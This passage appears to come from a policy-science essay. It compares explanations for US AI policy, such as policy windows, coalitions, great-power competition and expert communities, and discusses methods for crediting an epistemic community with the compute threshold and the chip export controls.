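| Great-power competition | Governments restrict their rivals but avoid slowing their own companies |

No single explanation fits all of the American record. Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT and used proposals that already existed, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Trump rescinded it on his first day in office, which fits the coalition theory best. But his own 2026 order followed an increase in what AI models could do, and Haas's theory comes closer to predicting that officials from opposing parties would respond to the same danger. The 10^26 threshold was higher than any known model's compute in 2023, so it suited the companies. The chip export controls suited both the desire to stay ahead of China and the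 beliefs of Buchanan's colleagues, so they don't help us choose between great-power competition and expert influence as explanations.

These explanations can also be combined. For example, a policy window may explain when the White House acted, and a network of experts may explain what it adopted.

### Dividing credit within a community

To show a community's influence, Haas recommended identifying its members and their beliefs, tracing what they did, and looking for plausible policies that their involvement had ruled out. Researchers should then compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and compare the same country before and after the community became active. Dunlop adds that researchers should look first at what officials learned, because a community's effect on the final policy is usually indirect.

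Dunlop also separates a policy's goals from the means of achieving them, which helps in analysing the American threshold. By July 2023 the White House had obtained commitments from companies about models more powerful than GPT-4, so officials may have chosen for themselves the goal of covering such models and taken only the measurement from specialists. Drafts and interviews could show whether specialists also taught them why these models needed attention.

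These methods measure the effect of a community as a whole, not the separate effects of its ideas, people and institutions. Cases where an idea arrived without the community would help separate them, but Haas's theory implies that such cases will be rare, because a community's members adopt its ideas, recruit one another and take jobs in the same institutions.

Under Cross's hypothesis, the unity that makes a community influential also makes its members easier to replace, which matters when assigning credit to individuals. In a very united community, any member would give much the same advice, so officials who lost one adviser could get the same recommendation from another. This may be true of Buchanan and the four White House colleagues who already shared his views on computing power.
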